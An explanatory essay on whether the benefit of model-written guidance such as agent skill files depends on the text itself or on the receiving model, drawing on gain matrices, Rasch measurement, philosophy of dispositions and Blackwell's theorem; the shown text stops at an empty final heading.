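# Is the usefulness of model-generated guidance a property of the guidance or of its pairing with a receiving model?

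## How guidance is scored by another model's gain

Language models increasingly write guidance for other language models, such as prompts, hints for hard problems, explanations of decisions, or longer files of procedures. Researchers often judge this guidance by how much it changes a second model's score on a set of tasks, since a text can read well and still not help. The change in score may describe the text itself, in which case it should also inform people who use a third model. Or it may describe only how one particular model responded to the text.

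Call a fixed piece of model-written guidance an *artefact*, and call the model that gets it and then does the tasks the *receiver*. The receiver's score on the same tasks without guidance is the baseline. The *gain* is the difference:

gain(a, r) = score(r with a) − score(r alone)

where a is the artefact and r is the receiver. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks alone and 58 with the artefact, the gain is 8 points. A gain below zero is *negative transfer*: the model did worse with the text than without it. The tasks, the tools and the grading have to stay the same between the two runs, or the subtraction mixes the effect of the artefact with the effect of something else.

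### Agent skills

Much of the recent measurement is of one kind of guidance, the agent skill. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and opening files. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced skills as organised folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can find and load, and compared building one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*). People write many skills and models write others, but the formula for gain is the same for both.

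A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions in plain text. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the model loads these parts in stages. At startup it sees only the name and description of each available skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When a task matches the description, the model reads all of SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them.

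Experiments often use a shorter route. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) put SKILL.md straight into the prompt and left the other files in the agent's workspace. The chip maker NVIDIA installs the skill and leaves the agent to find it, and one of its five scores measures whether the agent loads the right skill at the right time. These set-ups measure slightly different gains, because a model that never opens a good file gets nothing from it in NVIDIA's tests, whereas Yang and Fan's models always had the text in their prompt. The receiver in such tests is a model inside a *harness*, the surrounding program that supplies tools and standing instructions, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

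Comparing a model's scores with and without guidance is common practice. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks with automatic checks, ran every task under both conditions. The evaluation guide on the Agent Skills site recommends the same two runs, each from a clean start, and lets an author who is revising a skill use the previous version as the baseline. Yang and Fan added a control, an irrelevant skill of about the same length, because a longer prompt can change a model's score whatever it contains. Since baselines can differ in these ways, two gains are comparable only if they were measured against comparable baselines.

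### Reading a gain matrix

The gains for several receivers and several artefacts form a table called the *gain matrix*, with one row per receiver and one column per artefact. The example below uses invented numbers for a set of 100 spreadsheet repair tasks. Artefact A is a checklist, B is an earlier draft of it, and C is a long procedure that prescribes every step.

| Receiver | Score alone | Gain with A | Gain with B | Gain with C |
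|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | +4 | +1 | +14 |
| Medium | 50 | +8 | +5 | +7 |
| Large | 70 | +6 | +6 | −3 |

The rows form a *ladder of receivers*, a set of models ordered from weak to strong by their score without guidance (not by size, though larger models often score higher). In the first row, Small solves 30 tasks alone, 34 with A, 31 with B and 44 with C. In the last column, C helps Small a lot and Medium somewhat, but Large solves three fewer tasks with C than alone, perhaps because it already had a better method and dropped it to follow the prescribed steps.

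A gives a larger gain than B for Small and Medium, and the two tie for Large. A therefore *dominates* B over these receivers, meaning it is at least as good for each of them and better for at least one. On gains alone, nobody running any of these three models has a reason to prefer B.

Small gains ten points more from C than from A, while Medium and Large gain more from A. This is a *reversal*, or crossover. B and C also reverse, since Small and Medium do better with C and Large does better with B. For a fixed set of receivers, any two artefacts have identical gains for every receiver, or one dominates the other, or they reverse. Adding a receiver can turn dominance into a reversal but cannot remove an existing reversal.

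The column averages are 6 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. By this measure A and C are equally useful, although no receiver in the table gains the same amount from both. The tie depends on which receivers are included. C averages 10.5 to A's 6 if Large is left out, and 2 to A's 7 if Small is left out.

### Who treats usefulness as a property of what

People who publish one skill for everyone more or less treat usefulness as a property of the skill itself. The maintainers of Agent Skills advertise this kind of reuse, saying that a skill can be built once and used across any compatible agent. Strictly, they are promising only that the skill's folder will load, not that it will help every agent. The format also gives users little information about where a skill will help. Its optional compatibility field covers the intended product, system packages and network access. The format has no dedicated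 field for the models on which the author tested the skill or the gains the author found, though an author could record both in the free-form metadata field.

Skill marketplaces, as Yang and Fan describe them, typically treat quality as intrinsic to the skill, so a user who picks by star count assumes that one ranking holds for every model. In *Model Downgrade Testing Hardens Agent Skills*, the developer Phoenix (2026) defends a stricter version of this view. He argues that if a skill works only with Opus, Anthropic's strongest line at the time, the skill is bad and a good model has been compensating for its gaps. On this reading, a gain that varies between models indicates a defect in the text, so variation alone does not refute the artefact view. Phoenix recommends testing skills on weaker models. This would catch vague instructions or broken references, but it would miss artefact C, which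 harms the strongest models.

NVIDIA is somewhere in between. It calls the difference between scores with and without a skill "Skill Lift" and has published it for more than 300 skills, each tested with two agents. In its August 2026 figures, the average lift was 34 points with Claude Code and 29 with Codex, while averages for single products ranged from about 2 to about 46. NVIDIA concludes that the product matters more than the agent. The comparison is not quite fair, because a range over more than thirty products will tend to be wider than a gap between two averages, and two agents can have similar averages while ranking individual skills differently. Most of the skills also had only one attempt per task. Under the rule in NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*, a skill passes if every scored dimension passes for at least one supported agent. The overall verdict can therefore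 hide a skill that passes with one agent but not another, though the published file does give scores for each agent.

On the other view, a gain is a property of the pairing between guidance and receiving model. Yang and Fan found that a skill's gain on one model barely predicts its gain on another, so they assign usefulness to the combination of skill, project and model. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, likewise keep a separate gain for each pairing of a skill-writing model with a receiver. However, each skill there comes from the receiver's own past runs, so the same writer's text differs from one receiver to the next.

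Anthropic's guide to writing skills also says that effectiveness "depends on the underlying model" and tells skill authors to test with every model they plan to use. For Haiku, the small and cheap model, they should ask whether the skill gives enough guidance; for Opus, whether it avoids over-explaining. These needs can conflict, since detail that helps Haiku may be too much for Opus. The guide still recommends aiming for instructions that work well with all the models, which assumes that such instructions can usually be found. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* suggests that a plain description of what a skill should do may eventually be enough, with the model working out the rest. If so, the gain from detailed instructions will shrink as the receiving models improve, even if the wording stays the same.

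The disagreement affects which text to choose. Given the invented matrix, a publisher who must ship one text would probably ship A, because it makes no model perform worse. Someone who can match texts to models would give C to Small, which solves ten more tasks with C than with A. But matching requires more testing. Three texts and three models need nine guided runs and three baselines, and Yang and Fan want new measurements whenever the skill, the project or the model changes.

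### An early score for explanations

The dependence on the receiver was on record well before agent skills existed. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, wanted a way to compare methods that explain a model's decisions, usually by highlighting the words that mattered most. Their test has a teacher model and a student model. The student sees example texts with the teacher's verdicts and learns to predict what the teacher will say about new texts. One copy of the student also gets the teacher's explanations during training, and another copy does not. If A is the share of new texts on which student and teacher agree, then

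gain = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

Neither copy sees explanations at test time. Otherwise an "explanation" could encode the answer, for instance by highlighting the first words of a review for a positive verdict and the next few for a negative one. This gain comes from training, whereas the gain from a skill comes from reading it, but both are calculated by the same subtraction.

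Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score depends on the choice of student, how the student learns, and how many examples it gets. In one of their experiments, the gain varied even though the explanations were always highlights by human experts on film reviews and the student was always BERT-base, a small language model. When the learning procedure pushed the student's attention towards the highlighted words, the gain fell from 6.0 points with 600 training examples to 4.1 with 900 and 2.9 with 1,200. When the student instead had to predict the highlights as a second task, the gain rose from −0.3 to +1.0 and then +1.4 over the same numbers of examples.

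The choice of student also mattered. The team compared seven automatic highlighting methods and three controls (no explanation, random highlights, and highlights that leak the answer). Highlights taken from the teacher's attention ranked first with both BERT-base and the larger BERT-large, under both learning procedures. DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back to the input words, was far less stable. Under the second procedure, its average rank among the ten conditions was 9.5 with BERT-base and 2.0 with BERT-large.

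Pruthi and colleagues summarised such shifts with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Over all 21 pairings of student and learning procedure, τ averaged 0.52. Ties aside, two set-ups therefore ranked a given pair of methods in the same order about three times in four. They call this high agreement, which seems generous, though sampling noise must account for some of the differences in order. When they varied only the settings of one kind of student, such as its size and learning rate, τ rose to 0.95. They also used 30 crowdworkers, in three groups, as students and found no statistically significant difference between any two types of explanation.

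To avoid relying on one student, they propose scoring an explanation by its expected gain for a student drawn at random from some distribution, averaged over training-set sizes too. In practice they used a small, varied set of models. The score still depends on the distribution, which somebody has to choose.

### Teach2Eval and the single teaching score

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teach2Eval*, took the averaging step and made it the basis of a leaderboard. They wanted to rank large models by how well they teach small ones. The four students were LLaMA3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, MiniCPM-2B and InternLM2.5-1.8B, all with roughly one to two billion parameters. A student first answers a multiple-choice question. The teacher sees the question and the student's answer, but not the list of options, and writes a judgement and some advice. The student then answers again. After three rounds of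 advice, the student's improvement is its final accuracy minus its initial accuracy, and the teacher's score, which Zhou and colleagues call Comprehensive Ability, is the plain average over the M students:

CA = (1/M) × Σ (final accuracy of student j − initial accuracy of student j)

Across 26 teachers and 60 datasets, scores ranged from 10.07 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 0.91 for Yi1.5-6B-Chat. The ranking by teaching score differed somewhat from the ranking by direct test accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the highest accuracy when answering the questions itself, at 79.23%, but ranked eleventh as a teacher. Teaching scores also agreed with outside leaderboards better than direct accuracy did. Their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, was 0.911, compared with 0.775 for direct accuracy.

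The score rates the teacher rather than a particular piece of guidance. The teacher writes new advice for each student's answer, so no fixed text is reused across students, and a high score may reflect skill at tailoring advice. The score also compares the student's third revision with its first attempt, so any improvement the student would have made by simply trying again counts in the teacher's favour.

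Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of students mattered by removing each of the four in turn and recomputing the scores. The correlation with Chatbot Arena stayed between 0.907 and 0.911, which suggests that the average over small students doesn't depend much on any one of them. But the individual students might still rank the teachers differently, and because the set includes no large student, the test can't show whether the scores hold for larger models. A teacher whose advice helps a model of 1.5 billion parameters but confuses one of 70 billion would get the same score as a teacher whose advice helps both.

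## What it would mean for usefulness not to depend on the receiver

Teach2Eval gives each teacher a single number, and it could do so even if its four students disagreed completely about who taught best. People who call usefulness a property of the artefact usually mean something stronger than that. The phrase can cover at least five claims, and a result that refutes one of them may leave the next untouched. From strongest to weakest:

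- *Equal gains*: every receiver gains the same number of points from a given artefact.
- *Additive scores*: after a suitable rescaling, a score is the receiver's ability plus the artefact's quality.
- *Shared ranking*: all receivers put the artefacts in the same order.
- *Dominance*: some artefacts dominate others, though other pairs may reverse.
- *Average usefulness*: each artefact has an average gain over a stated receiver population, meaning a set of receivers with a weight for each.

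All five concern a particular set of receivers and a fixed set of tasks.

### Equal gains and additive scores

Equal gains hold if each artefact a has one number q(a) such that

gain(a, r) = q(a) for every receiver r

A matrix in which A adds 6 points and B adds 2, for Small, Medium and Large alike, satisfies this. One artefact whose true gain differs between two receivers refutes it. (Measured gains always differ a little by chance, hence "true".)

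In one experiment, unlike in their main tests, Huang and colleagues gave the same text to six receivers. GPT-5.4-mini had written it from GPT-5.4's attempts at spreadsheet tasks. The text added 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. Part of that difference may be chance, but hardly anyone would expect exactly equal gains, and they are impossible across a wide enough range of ability, because a model that solves 97 out of 100 tasks without help can't solve 6 more.

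Points also aren't worth the same all along the scale. Going from 90 to 95 halves a model's failures, whereas going from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth of them. Additive scores allow for this by stretching or squeezing the scale first:

M(score of r with a) = t(r) + q(a)

M is some strictly increasing function, so rescaling keeps scores in the same order. t(r) is the receiver's ability, and q(a) is the artefact's quality, which is zero when there is no guidance. Equal gains are the special case in which M leaves scores unchanged and t(r) is the receiver's score without guidance, so equal gains imply additive scores.

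In the invented table below, M is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. A doubles every receiver's odds and B quadruples them.

| Receiver | Score alone | With A | With B | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 33 | 50 | +13 | +30 |
| Medium | 50 | 67 | 80 | +17 | +30 |
| Large | 80 | 89 | 94 | +9 | +14 |

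The gains in points differ, but on the log-odds scale A adds 0.69 for every model and B adds 1.39. Small with B scores the same as Medium alone, and Medium with B scores the same as Large alone.

The general theory behind such tables is additive conjoint measurement. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out axioms for it in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964). Physicists can justify adding weights by joining two lumps of clay and weighing the result, but nobody can join two abilities that way. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer explain how the theory works without such an operation. It starts with the order of the outcomes for every combination of two factors, then considers whether some increasing rescaling makes each outcome the sum of a row part and a column part. If one does, both factors have scales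 with a common unit, so B can be compared with a step up the ladder.

The theory doesn't fix the rescaling in advance, so to refute additive scores altogether, one must show that no increasing function makes them additive, not just that the log-odds scale fails to.

### Comparing texts without reference to the reader

The log-odds version comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Rasch recounts in *On Specific Objectivity* that in 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed at school. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts weren't comparable. Rasch had about 500 other pupils read two or three of the texts each and found that errors on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional. He therefore modelled the expected number of errors as a product of the pupil's weakness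 and the text's difficulty.

Years later Rasch explained the same model, applied to reading speed, to the economist Ragnar Frisch. If one fixes the total number of words a person reads from two texts, how that total splits between them depends only on the ratio of the texts' easiness, because the term for the person cancels. Frisch kept returning to this during the conversation, and it took Rasch some days to see why it mattered.

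For answers that are simply right or wrong, Rasch set the odds of success equal to the person's ability times the question's easiness. The same cancellation works for guidance. Suppose that a receiver attempts a task twice, independently, once with A and once with B, and that its odds are z × e(A) and z × e(B), where z is its ability on that task. Then

P(only the attempt with B succeeds) / P(only the attempt with A succeeds) = e(B) / e(A)

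and z has dropped out. In the table above the ratio is 2 for every receiver. If all the tasks are equally hard, Small succeeds in exactly one of the two attempts on about 50 tasks in 100, and Large on only about 16, but two thirds of those lone successes come with B in both cases. A ratio that truly changed between receivers would refute the log-odds version.

Rasch called such comparisons *specifically objective*. Without this property, he wrote, a conclusion about some people depends on which others are included in the comparison. He likened this to comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle and finding that the answer changed with the heights of the books on a shelf.

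A good overall fit doesn't establish the property. Perline and colleagues took nine yes/no items about 490 people released on parole, such as schooling and prior convictions, and scaled them in two ways, with the Rasch model and with a program that searched for the best rescaling. The two sets of item estimates correlated at 0.985, and the overall fit statistic looked, if anything, too good. The team then split the people into six groups by total score and tested whether each item was equally "easy" in every group. Six of the nine items failed. An artefact's apparent quality could likewise fit well across a whole matrix and still drift from weak receivers to strong ones, so a serious check has to compare the two ends of the ladder. (Psychometricians also dispute whether fitting a Rasch model amounts to measurement at all, a debate covered in *Measurement Theory*, but a developer choosing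 a prompt can probably ignore it.)

### A shared ranking is weaker

Someone who only has to pick a text may not care about the size of the gains. A shared ranking holds if, for any artefacts a and b and any receivers r and r′,

gain(a, r) > gain(b, r) exactly when gain(a, r′) > gain(b, r′)

Additive scores imply that all receivers share one ranking of guidance. Because M is strictly increasing, any receiver scores higher with a than with b exactly when q(a) is greater than q(b), and that comparison doesn't depend on the receiver. One true reversal, in which one receiver scores higher with a and another scores higher with b, refutes a shared ranking.

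The converse is false, because options can rank the same for two receivers even when quality doesn't add the same amount to each receiver's ability. Suppose an artefact lifts Small from 40 to 70 and Large from 50 to 60. Both do better with it than without it, so the two options rank the same for both. But Small has overtaken Large, which couldn't happen if quality added the same amount to each receiver's ability.

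A matrix can fail even when no receiver overtakes another:

| Receiver | Score alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 38 | 60 |
| Medium | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Large | 55 | 70 | 75 |

All three receivers do best with B and worst alone, and they rank in the same order in every column. Suppose the scores are additive on some scale. Medium alone (40) beats Small with A (38), so the step from Small to Medium is worth more than A. Large with A (70) beats Medium with B (65), so the step from Medium to Large is worth more than B's advantage over A. Together, these imply that the step from Small to Large is worth more than B. Large alone should therefore beat Small with B, but Large alone scores 55 and Small with B scores 60. No increasing rescaling can make the scores additive, because the argument uses only their order.

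This table violates the condition called *double cancellation*. Perline and colleagues propose counting violations across all the three-by-three blocks of a larger matrix, and point out that even a matrix with no violations may not be additive. Very small matrices, however, pass too easily. With two receivers and one artefact, some rescaling always makes the matrix additive as long as there are no ties, both gains have the same sign and neither receiver overtakes the other.

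A shared ranking would still be valuable. A developer could compare ten drafts of the guidance on a cheap model and give the best one to an expensive model, but wouldn't know how much the expensive model would gain from it.

### Dominance and averages

In symbols, artefact a dominates b if

gain(a, r) ≥ gain(b, r) for every r, with > for at least one

In the invented matrix of spreadsheet repairs, checklist A dominated its earlier draft B, but whether the long procedure C beat either of them depended on the receiver. This is a *partial order*, in which only some pairs have a winner. A single receiver that truly gains more from B would refute the claim that A dominates B. Refuting the claim that a matrix contains any dominance requires finding a reversal or a complete tie in every pair of columns. A shared ranking guarantees dominance between any two artefacts whose gains differ, but we can't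 infer anything about the other pairs from one dominant pair.

Rasch imagines dropping two ashtrays from six heights. The heavy one survives the four lowest drops and the light one only the two lowest. No height favours the light ashtray, so the heavy one dominates, but at four of the six heights the results are identical. A tester who tried only low and very high drops would have judged the ashtrays equally strong. Similarly, testing guidance on receivers that solve nearly everything or nearly nothing reveals little about which guidance is better.

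Average usefulness is always available:

U(a) = Σ w(r) × gain(a, r), with weights w(r) that add up to 1

The column averages of the spreadsheet matrix weight all receivers equally. A weighted average over receivers exists for any matrix of gains, so one can object only to the choice of receivers or weights. How to make that choice is a separate problem.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software-engineering skills, with ten tasks for each skill, in four combinations of agent program and model. They report each skill's mean gain over the four combinations, and conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the configuration and is not intrinsic. The mean is consistent with that conclusion because it can be calculated even when the four gains differ.

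One of their main reasons is that the effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between two agent programs, Codex and Claude Code, running the same model, Kimi-K2.6. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran each task once with the skill and once without, and 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect overall. A skill with no effect will show opposite signs in two noisy tests about half the time, so if most of these skills have no effect, we would expect roughly as many sign changes as they found.

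### Helping every receiver and being best for every receiver

"This skill works with any model" could mean that every model does better with the skill than without it. It could also mean that no model would do better with a different skill. Both are claims of dominance, but the first compares the skill with having no guidance, which has a gain of zero by definition, and the second compares it with other skills.

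Huang and colleagues gave the same skill to six receivers, and all six did better with it than with no guidance, though the gains were far from equal. Han and colleagues tested a skill called viper-configuration, which had a positive effect in all four configurations and added 17.7 points on average. It led agents to use the library expected for the tasks, whereas in half of the runs without it, agents never added the library and wrote their own configuration loader. Neither result shows that the skill was the best guidance available for any receiver. A two-line note naming the library might have helped one agent more than the skill did and another less, but nobody tested that.

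An artefact can also be better than its rivals for every receiver and still harm some receivers. If A gives Small +5 and Large −1, while B gives Small +2 and Large −4, A is better than B for both, but Large does better without either. A shared ranking settles whether to use guidance at all only if it includes "no guidance" as an option.

One case of true negative transfer refutes the claim that a text helps every receiver. Huang and colleagues report an apparent case, in which a second skill, written by the same writer from the weakest model's runs, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. The claim that a text is best for every receiver fails if even one receiver does better with another text, even when the original helps them all. This claim is also much harder to support, because a tester can compare the text with only a few of the possible alternatives.

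### Receivers built to disagree

So far the set of receivers has been small and given in advance. If the set includes every conceivable receiver, all of the stronger claims are false.

For any two different texts, a and b, a programmer can wrap a model in a few lines of code that return blank answers if the prompt contains the exact wording of a and otherwise let the model work as usual. If the model solves something alone and something with b, this receiver does worse with a than with b or with nothing. Swapping the two texts in the code produces a receiver that does worse with b. So no text dominates another over all conceivable receivers, and no text helps all of them. Averaging equally over every possible assignment of scores to texts doesn't separate them either, because by symmetry every text has the same average score and an average gain of zero.

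Anyone who thinks usefulness belongs to the artefact therefore has to name a class of receivers. Rasch did the equivalent for his own theory. *Specific objectivity* quotes his definition, under which one should be able to compare stimuli whichever individuals were involved, but only "within a class considered". For a skill file, a sensible class might be models that can read its language, have the tools it mentions, and contain no special rule for that file. Blackwell's order, from decision theory, uses a much stricter class, since it ranks sources of information by what ideal decision-makers could do with them.

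Anyone who claims that usefulness doesn't depend on the receiver has to specify the class of receiving models before seeing the results. If they then exclude each model that does worse with the guidance, arguing that it can't follow good guidance, they make the claim true by definition.

A good reply to the contrived receivers is that one can construct a similar counterexample for almost any useful property. For any food, one can describe an animal that it would poison, and sometimes a real one exists (chocolate is toxic to dogs). Nutritionists still call lentils nutritious, meaning nutritious for humans, with exceptions for people with allergies. If wrapped models show that usefulness is relational, it is relational in the same undisputed way that nutrition is.

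So the argument makes the fully relational view only trivially true. If "usefulness depends on the receiver" means only that some possible receiver would respond differently, it is true of every artefact before anyone runs an experiment, and it gives no reason to expect two models in actual use to respond differently. Like the opposing view, the relational view needs a specified class of receivers, and it needs an account of how much the gains or rankings vary within that class. Yang and Fan's result that a skill's gain on one model barely predicts its gain on another is a testable claim of this kind.

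### Usefulness as a disposition

Even if gains vary a good deal between ordinary receivers, a file nobody has opened could already be useful, and usefulness could still be a property of the text. Two distinctions from philosophy help separate these ideas.

The first distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) opens with the examples of mass, which we have because of how we are, and weight, which we have because of how we interact with the world. By the philosopher David Lewis's test, perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties but may differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. Copies of a text file are close to perfect duplicates. The skill that Huang and colleagues tested added 1.8 points in one setting and 9.5 in another, so by Lewis's test the gain a copy actually produces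 is extrinsic.

But weight is extrinsic too, and moving two objects to a new place doesn't reverse which is heavier. A brick that outweighs a book on Earth also outweighs it on the Moon. Weight is mass times the local strength of gravity, so its logarithm is a term for the object plus a term for the place, as in an additive score. Finding that gain is extrinsic therefore rules out equal gains but leaves the other four claims open.

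A relational property can arguably involve nothing outside the thing that has it, as when a person has longer legs than arms. Similarly, if a skill file's fifth step contradicts its second, the file has a relational fault whichever model reads it. Relations between two things can also be intrinsic to the pair, as being one metre apart plausibly is, or extrinsic, as being equally popular is, because it depends on other people.

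The gain from guidance depends on the task as well as on the guidance and the receiving model. *SkillEval* (2026) compared results for human-written skills that appear with identical text in several tasks. The spreadsheet skill xlsx did almost nothing on some tasks and much more on others, with a gap of up to 66.7 percentage points, while the gap for pddl-skills was 7.4 points. *SkillEval* cites this spread as a reason to also measure reusable properties of the skill document. The spread shows that one task is a poor guide to a skill's general quality, but it doesn't establish that the document has a general quality to measure.

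The second distinction concerns dispositions, such as solubility and fragility. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus condition (being put into water) and a manifestation (dissolving). On the simplest analysis, a thing has the disposition if and only if it would show the manifestation under that condition. By analogy, an artefact is useful to receiver r on tasks T if r would score higher on T with it than without it. A file can therefore be useful to r even if no model has ever loaded it.

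Usefulness is defined only for a specified kind of receiver, just as solubility is defined only for a specified solvent. Salt, for example, dissolves in water but not in cooking oil. Once the kind of receiver is specified, the usefulness of guidance doesn't depend on whether any such receiver ever reads it.

Lewis also held that all dispositions are intrinsic to the things that have them, though other philosophers dispute this. If he was right, the skill in Huang and colleagues' experiment is disposed to add about 2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 9 for Qwen3.5-35B, and both dispositions are intrinsic to the text. The skill's whole column of the gain matrix could then be a property of the guidance, even though each entry is defined relative to a receiver. Defenders of the artefact view still have to show that one number, or at least one ranking, can represent the column.

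This only works if the description of the receiver is exact. *SkillDuet* (2026) extracted a set of skills from a model's own attempts at ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks, then trained the model on those tasks by reinforcement learning for 150 steps. The skills stayed fixed and were not used in the training. At each step, the researchers compared eight attempts per task without the skills to four with them. The average gain from the skills was 26.98 percentage points over the first 50 steps, 9.64 over the next 50 and −2.00 over the last 50.

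The skills stopped being useful to "the current model" without any change to their text, because that phrase now referred to a different model. Philosophers call this a "mere Cambridge change". The usual example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although his death itself changed nothing in her. The skills are still as useful as before to the model as it was at step 1, and anyone who had saved a copy of that model could confirm this.

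Dispositions can also fail to show themselves. A fragile glass in thick packing doesn't break when someone drops it, and many philosophers would say that the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a skill that the agent never opens, as can happen in NVIDIA's tests, produces no gain, but that is poor evidence against the text's usefulness. An object can also break when struck without being fragile. Lewis imagined a sturdy styrofoam dish near someone who hates the sound that styrofoam makes and tears the dish apart whenever anything strikes it. Yang and Fan's control for prompt length guards against a similar mistake with skills, which is to credit a skill's content for a gain that comes from the length of the prompt.

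## What information theory and decision theory allow

A result in decision theory ranks some pairs of texts the same way for a very large class of ideal reasoners, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. The guarantee weakens quickly when a real receiver falls short of ideal reasoning.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare *experiments*, his term for sources of evidence about an unknown state of the world. Formally, an experiment specifies the probability of each outcome given each possible state. A hint fits this definition if the state is the right answer to a question and the outcomes are the hints a receiver might get.

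A decision problem is a set of actions, with a loss for each action in each state. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, calls one experiment *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, someone who sees the result of the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second.

The second experiment is a *garbling* of the first if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second's outcome by adding randomness to the first's. Blackwell's theorem, in the modern wording of *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the second experiment is a garbling of the first exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any loss function, weakly prefers the first.

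Half of this is easy to show. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that someone with the clean signal can add the noise themselves and then apply whatever rule a person with the noisy signal would use.

The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if signal 2 is not a garbling of signal 1, meaning that adding noise to signal 1 cannot produce it, then somebody has a reason to prefer signal 2. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. For each signal, take the set of all behaviours it makes possible, where a behaviour gives the probability of each action in each state. The set is convex, because a person can always toss a coin to choose between two behaviours. If signal 2 is not a garbling of signal 1, the behaviour "repeat signal 2" lies outside signal 1's set, and a flat surface separates the two. If the coefficients of that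 surface are used as payoffs, the holder of signal 2 does strictly better than the holder of signal 1.

In 1951 Blackwell could prove this half only for two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes and gives a new proof without that restriction.

### Two hints, and a third

Suppose a question has the answer yes or no, with even odds. Hint A is right 90% of the time and hint B is right 70% of the time, whichever the answer is. Flipping A with a 25% chance produces B, because

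0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

By the theorem, A is at least as valuable as B to every ideal decision-maker. A also carries more information in Claude Shannon's sense, meaning that it reduces uncertainty more on average. A provides about 0.53 bits and B about 0.12, where 1 bit completely settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

For two states and two outcomes, Blackwell gives a simple test for comparing hints. If the odds start even, each hint moves the probability of "yes" to one of two values. Hint A moves it to 10% or 90%, and hint B moves it to 30% or 70%. One hint is more informative than another exactly when the range between its two values contains the other's range, so A is more informative than B.

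Now add hint C, which is always "yes" when the answer is yes and is "yes" half the time when the answer is no. C moves the probability of yes to 0% or 67%, so neither A's range nor C's contains the other. A is better for plain guessing, with 90% right against 75%. But suppose the question is whether anyone still needs a file. Deleting an unneeded file earns 1 point, deleting a needed one loses 20, and leaving the file alone earns nothing. After a "no" from A, deletion has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so a sensible receiver never deletes. A "no" from C is always correct and comes up a quarter of the time, so C is worth 0.25 points per question and A is worth nothing, even though C carries less information than A (about 0.31 bits).

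A hint with less information can be the better hint for a particular job, even among ideal receivers. Two equally able receivers can rank the same hints in opposite orders if they face different losses.

With more than two states, comparable pairs of experiments become scarce. Blackwell considered an experiment whose chance of "yes" is 0, 0.5 and 1 in three states. It is more informative than a weak experiment with chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last figure changes to 0.62, the second experiment is still weak, but the two are no longer comparable because adding noise to the first cannot reproduce the second exactly. Guidance on repairing spreadsheets bears on far more than three possible states, so Blackwell's order, which is partial like dominance in a gain matrix, probably ranks very few pairs of real skill files.

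Sometimes one source of information is the best choice for every purpose. In an example from Blackwell, a statistician knows how common two traits are and wants to find out whether they are independent or overlap at some other known rate. The statistician can sample people who have the first trait, people who lack it, people who have the second, or people who lack the second. Sampling from the rarest of these four groups is the most informative choice, whatever the statistician plans to do with the result.

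### Receivers that can't read or can't refuse

The theorem allows receivers to differ in goals and prior beliefs but not in competence. Each reads the whole signal, knows how reliable it is, and takes the best action given that information. Each can also ignore the signal and act the same way regardless, so in this theory a signal never has negative value.

Suppose hint A is encrypted and one receiver has no key. That receiver gains nothing from A but still gains from B, so it ranks the two hints in the opposite order from the other receivers. Or suppose a receiver can read A but always follows it. It will score 90% regardless of how well it could do alone, which is a gain of 40 points from a baseline of 50% and a loss of 5 from a baseline of 95%. The table shows gains in percentage points and assumes that the hints are equally reliable on every question.

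| Receiver | Score alone | Gain with A (encrypted) | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses; has the key; obeys | 50 | +40 | +20 |
| Guesses; has no key; obeys what it can read | 50 | 0 | +20 |
| Knows most answers; has the key; obeys | 95 | −5 | −25 |
| Knows 90% of answers for certain, guesses the rest; has the key; uses hints only when guessing | 95 | +4 | +2 |

The missing key reverses the ranking of A and B. The obedient expert still does better with A than with B, but does best with neither. The last two receivers score the same without guidance and read the same text, differing only in when they follow it, so a baseline score is not enough to predict a gain.

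None of this contradicts Blackwell's theorem. To the receiver without a key, encrypted A is in effect an uninformative signal, which is a garbling of any signal. The theorem would hold again if we described each signal as the receiver manages to read it. But then we would be comparing texts as read by a particular receiver, which is what people who hold the relational view say we should compare.

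### Usable information

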